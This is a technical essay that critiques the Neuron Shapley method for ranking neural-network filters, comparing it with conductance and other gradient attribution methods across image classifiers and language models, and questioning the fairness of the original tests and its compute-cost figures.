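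The second shortcut comes from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to spend a limited number of trials on many uncertain options. Ghorbani and Zou want only the top 100 filters, so they track a margin of error for each filter's score. They keep sampling a filter only while the score in 100th place lies within its margin, because a filter clearly above or below that score needs no more samples. After t samples, the margin is

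√(2 · ln(2/δ) · variance / t) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where δ sets how often the margin may be wrong. On the face classifier, this shortcut needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

The same formula raises a doubt about the Inception-v3 run, which sets δ to 0.1 and is meant to stop when no filter is uncertain by more than a tolerance of 0.0001. The second term alone stays above 0.0001 until t reaches about 70,000, and the filter in 100th place remains uncertain until then. But the paper reports 3,000 random orders, each of which gives a filter at most one sample. Either the run stopped for some other reason or one of the printed figures is wrong.

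The ranking may still be good, since Ghorbani and Zou found on the face classifier that these margins are pessimistic. But most of the 3,000 orders stop before removing 1,500 filters, so the average filter has a measured drop in only about 260 of them. Each measurement uses 128 images, so accuracy changes in steps of 0.8 percentage points. These measurements are enough to identify a few filters with large effects, but the ranking of the thousands with tiny effects is probably mostly noise.

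### The comparisons

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance level. With conductance, twice as many filters had to be removed to do the same damage. Both rankings are far better than random selection, which would have to remove about 1,700 filters to destroy the network's accuracy.

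Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one class. They measured the share of that class's images that the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the four classes they present, removing the top 40 filters greatly reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. They compared Neuron Shapley with conductance on only one of these classes, carousels.

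The other two experiments try to repair a network by removing filters. The face classifier had learned to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, but on a second dataset, designed to represent four groups equally, it was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised this figure to 81.9%. In the other experiment, an attacker changed images slightly so that Inception-v3 would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. Removing 16 filters reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can still fool the repaired network, as the paper acknowledges.

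| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed before Inception-v3 guesses at random | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousels recognised after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousels recognised after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Face classifier's accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on clean images afterward (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

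In the face repair, conductance removed 105 filters and Neuron Shapley removed "many fewer". The carousel figures come from 25 test images, so the gaps of 44 and 32 percentage points are differences of 11 and 8 images. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are for a single class.

### How the tests favour Neuron Shapley

Every test measures the effect of holding several filters at their average outputs. Neuron Shapley computes its scores by ablating filters in this way, in random orders, and measuring the effect on the same kind of metric, while conductance does not use ablation.

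An attribution method can do much better when its scoring closely matches the test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, tests connections by replacing activations with their values on a second prompt. On one task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when it used those values and 0.29 when it used averages. A mismatch does not always matter, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested groups of neurons chosen by two gradient methods and found them about equally necessary whether the test replaced their activations with zeros or averages.

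Matching the scores to the test is a strength for someone who wants to find filters to remove, but it makes success on the test weak evidence of fair credit. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues train scores directly to put a model's components in the most useful order. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Yet its scores are not shares of a total, because adding a constant to every score would change nothing, as Arora and colleagues point out.

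The methods also used different amounts of data for the overall ranking. Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000 images, whereas conductance used 100 images, as in the original conductance paper. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so those 100 images left out at least 900 of them. This difference cannot explain the carousel result, where both methods used 25 images, or the face repair, where both used half of the second dataset.

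The face repair has a different problem, which is that the paper does not name the metric it used for conductance. Neuron Shapley scored filters by accuracy, which has no useful gradient, so conductance needed a surrogate. Suppose a filter adds 2 to the score for "man" on a photograph of a woman, and the classifier wrongly predicts "man". If the metric is the score of the predicted class, as in the original conductance experiments, the filter's conductance is +2 and it seems helpful. If the metric is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, the filter's conductance is −2 and it is a candidate for removal. A poor surrogate could therefore hide the filters that a repair should remove.

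The choice of metric also affects the attack experiment. Neuron Shapley's metric was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, so a filter that helps classify clean images scored lower and was less likely to be removed. Conductance could use a similar metric, for example the log-probability of the attacker's label on the altered image minus that of the correct label on the original. The paper does not say whether it did. If conductance used only the attacker's label, the fall in clean-image accuracy to 53.2% reflects a missing term in the metric rather than a weakness of gradients.

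Removing the top-ranked units is also a fairly easy test to pass. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the MLP neurons of a Llama model by how active they were. Removing the most active ones reduced its measure of the model's confidence to 0.37, compared with 19.77 when neurons were removed at random. But *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that activation is a poor guide to which parts a model can do without. It ranked the rows of another Llama model's weight matrices, where each row produces one output of a layer, and set 30% of them to zero. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

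| Score used to rank rows | Lowest-ranked 30% removed | Highest-ranked 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size × activation | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |

All four rankings identify rows whose removal ruins the model, but only the last two, which trace the output back through the network, also identify rows whose removal does little damage. Ghorbani and Zou removed low-ranked filters in a separate experiment on dropout, but not in their comparison with conductance.

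Some of the success in the middle column comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as each method had, but picked them at random. Perplexity rose from 97.8 to 1,301 for Integrated Gradients, so its choice of rows within a layer mattered. For relevance propagation it fell from 830 to 459, so that method's choice was worse than random. Neither the Shapley nor the conductance results for Inception-v3 include this control.

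Conductance may not be the strongest gradient method for these tests. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it had performed best in earlier work. But gradient × activation was better than conductance at predicting the effect of removing a filter in the original conductance paper's ablation tests.

The single-class experiments did include leave-one-out scores among the alternatives, and Neuron Shapley beat those too. But with only 25 images, most filters probably tied at zero, for the reason given in the previous section.

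### The equal-cost claim

Ghorbani and Zou ran both methods on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ranking Inception's filters took 21 hours with Neuron Shapley and 19 hours with conductance. They estimate that Neuron Shapley used 45 million forward passes, while conductance used 46 million gradient computations, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

The first estimate contains an arithmetic error. The paper gives the product of 3,000 orders and 1,500 filters as 45 million, when it is 4.5 million. A total of 45 million would be right for 30,000 orders, but the running time fits 4.5 million better. At 45 million passes, each machine would have put a batch of 128 images through Inception-v3 every 0.17 seconds, which is implausibly fast for 12 processor cores, while 4.5 million passes would have allowed 1.7 seconds per batch.

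The larger error is in the amount of computation reported for conductance. The experiments computed each filter's score separately, on its own machine. Computing a separate gradient for every filter, at 50 steps for each of 100 images, would take 86 million gradients, which is the same order of magnitude as the reported 46 million. But one backward pass covers all the filters. With the formula that Shrikumar and colleagues had published two years earlier, conductance therefore needs only about 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

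The reported figures imply that each gradient computation took about 0.15 seconds on one machine. At that speed, one machine could finish 5,000 of them in about 12 minutes, instead of 19 hours on 100 machines. The exact time would differ because a full backward pass does somewhat more work than computing a derivative for one filter in a late layer, but the extra work is too small to offset a difference of several thousandfold.

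The pass counts also don't account for batch size. Each of Neuron Shapley's 4.5 million forward passes covers 128 images, which makes 576 million single-image forward passes. If a forward and a backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass alone, conductance on 100 images is equivalent to 15,000 single-image forward passes. Neuron Shapley therefore used about 38,000 times as much computation.

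The comparison could therefore have given conductance the same data as Neuron Shapley. Scoring all 25,000 images at 50 steps each would take 1.25 million gradient computations, which 100 machines could finish in about half an hour at the same speed. The comparison could also have started from the filters' average outputs, to match the ablations, and used the probability of the correct class instead of accuracy. The published results don't show how much of Neuron Shapley's lead would remain with these changes.

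### Shapley values from derivatives

Shapley values can sometimes be computed from gradients, so the choice between the two methods is not strictly one between Shapley values and gradients. As the section on interactions showed for neurons in one layer, first and second derivatives give the exact Shapley values when the metric is quadratic, by splitting each pairwise interaction equally. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) uses the same result to select both the parameters and the training examples for fine-tuning a language model, without sampling random orders.

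Chu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MODEL SHAPLEY*, apply a second-order approximation to the parameters of large language models and need only one backpropagation. Calculating every second derivative would take far too much computation, so they use blockwise Fisher information, which estimates how two parameters interact from the product of their first derivatives, averaged over examples. The method keeps these products only for parameters in the same block. They report that the scores help with fine-tuning selected parameters and compressing models.

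This method scores individual parameters, not neurons. But in a game with only pairwise interactions, the scores of all the weights leading into a neuron add up to the Shapley value the neuron would get as a single player. The neuron gets full credit for each interaction between two of its own weights, and half the credit for each interaction between one of its weights and an outside weight. A parameter method like this could therefore rank neurons too.

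The quadratic approximation would still have the limits of gradients. It drops the products between blocks, so it misses any interaction between neurons in different blocks. If each block lies within one layer, it misses all interactions between layers. It also extrapolates from the intact network. In Inception-v3, accuracy drops steeply and then stays near zero once about a tenth of the filters are removed, and no quadratic approximation around the intact network can fit both the drop and the flat stretch. The ranking might still be useful, even though the scores would no longer be accurate shares of the total.

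The equal split of pairwise interactions can also make sampling more efficient. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each random order of neurons with its reverse. Every other neuron comes before neuron i in exactly one of the two orders, so if all interactions are pairwise, a single pair of orders gives the exact Shapley values. If some interactions involve more than two neurons, the pairing only reduces the noise.

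Fan and colleagues work with small networks in which each connection applies a learned function to its input. They compute Shapley values one layer at a time, so these scores also miss interactions between layers. When the range of inputs changed, the Shapley values gave more consistent rankings than the size of the learned functions did, but the experiments included no comparison with gradient scores.

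### Larger players in larger models

Other researchers still use sampling but reduce the number of players. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies Multiperturbation Shapley Analysis, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the players, to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The players are the model's 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. For arithmetic questions, the paper uses a metric with no useful gradient, the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the right one.

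They removed experts according to their scores for simple arithmetic and tested the model on school-level word problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered the score by 14 points, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. The arithmetic scores can therefore be used to find which experts the model needs on a harder task and which it can mostly do without. Removing one expert in the second layer lowered average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, whereas removing the other seven in that layer made little difference.

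The computation took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor. It covered 1,000 orders of 256 experts, or 256,000 ablated models at about three seconds each. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, which would require 980 times as many runs for the same number of orders. Truncation and bandit sampling would help, but Dixit and colleagues leave faster sampling to future work.

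Their other case study shows an advantage of ablation over gradients. They scored each of the 1,987 filters in a face-generating network by its effect on every pixel of the image. One ablated run shows the effect on all pixels, while a backward run gives derivatives for only one output number. A colour face 64 pixels wide and 64 high has 12,288 values, so computing gradient scores for all of them takes 12,288 backward runs, while ablating each filter in turn takes 1,987 runs. Gradients still need less computation than Shapley values from 1,000 orders, which take almost 2 million runs.

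*Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses Shapley values to decide which experts to prune. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) treats whole attention and feed-forward layers as the players. It removes at most four layers at a time, because models missing many layers perform no better than chance, and it reduces computation further by sampling neighbouring layers. The estimate therefore cannot detect interactions between layers that it never removes together, which is the same weakness that Ghorbani and Zou attribute to gradients.

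The Shapley value itself may also be a poor guide for pruning. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* finds that averaging over all orders gives too much weight to redundant parameters. In the three-neuron example from the section on fair credit, one of the two substitutes is safe to remove, yet both have positive Shapley values.

### Tests on language models

In language models, researchers have mostly compared gradient scores with direct interventions rather than with Shapley values. Mueller and colleagues ranked the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers, kept the top-ranked ones, and replaced the values passing through the rest. They did this for ten shares of connections kept, from 0.1% to 100%, and measured how far the reduced model's behaviour was from the full model's. The table gives this distance (lower is better) on three tests for which they could feasibly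 run exact patching, which replaces one connection at a time and measures the result.

| Ranking method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gradient methods estimate what exact patching measures, yet they did much better in both tests on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is so slow. They also note that the exact effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Either way, gradient scores can be less accurate for each connection and still yield a better group. But the benchmark has no Shapley method, and its units are connections between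 large components, so its results cannot settle the dispute over neurons.

Single neurons are even harder to test directly. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in the model's loss on its own reasoning. The median effect was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone can cause. The individual effects summed to a negative number in all 50 groups of 100 neurons, but removing a whole group at once raised the loss in 45 of them.

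The paper concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. That may be true, but if most of the individual measurements are smaller than the rounding error, a small bias in the rounding could also make all 50 sums negative. Either way, leave-one-out effects are a poor standard for judging other scores in such a model. Shapley sampling also subtracts two nearly equal losses whenever it removes a neuron, so it has the same rounding problem until enough neurons are missing to make the differences larger. A derivative avoids this subtraction, but it measures the slope rather than the effect of removing a neuron.

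Comparing only the top of two rankings also reveals little about the rest. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked the neurons of Pythia-1B with two versions of a gradient method, one of which blocks influence that passes through later MLP layers. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The two versions would look nearly equivalent in a test that removes only the top 50 neurons, but a researcher studying the top 1,024 would get mostly different neurons from each.

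The direct comparison by Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, reversed the 2020 result. Their gradient method agreed with group ablation far better than Neuron Shapley, which barely beat random choice. Early truncation may partly explain this. If each order stops after a tenth of the neurons are removed, a neuron's drop is measured in only one order in ten, so 100 orders would give about ten noisy measurements per neuron. Neuron Shapley may therefore have had too little data in this comparison, as conductance did in 2020.
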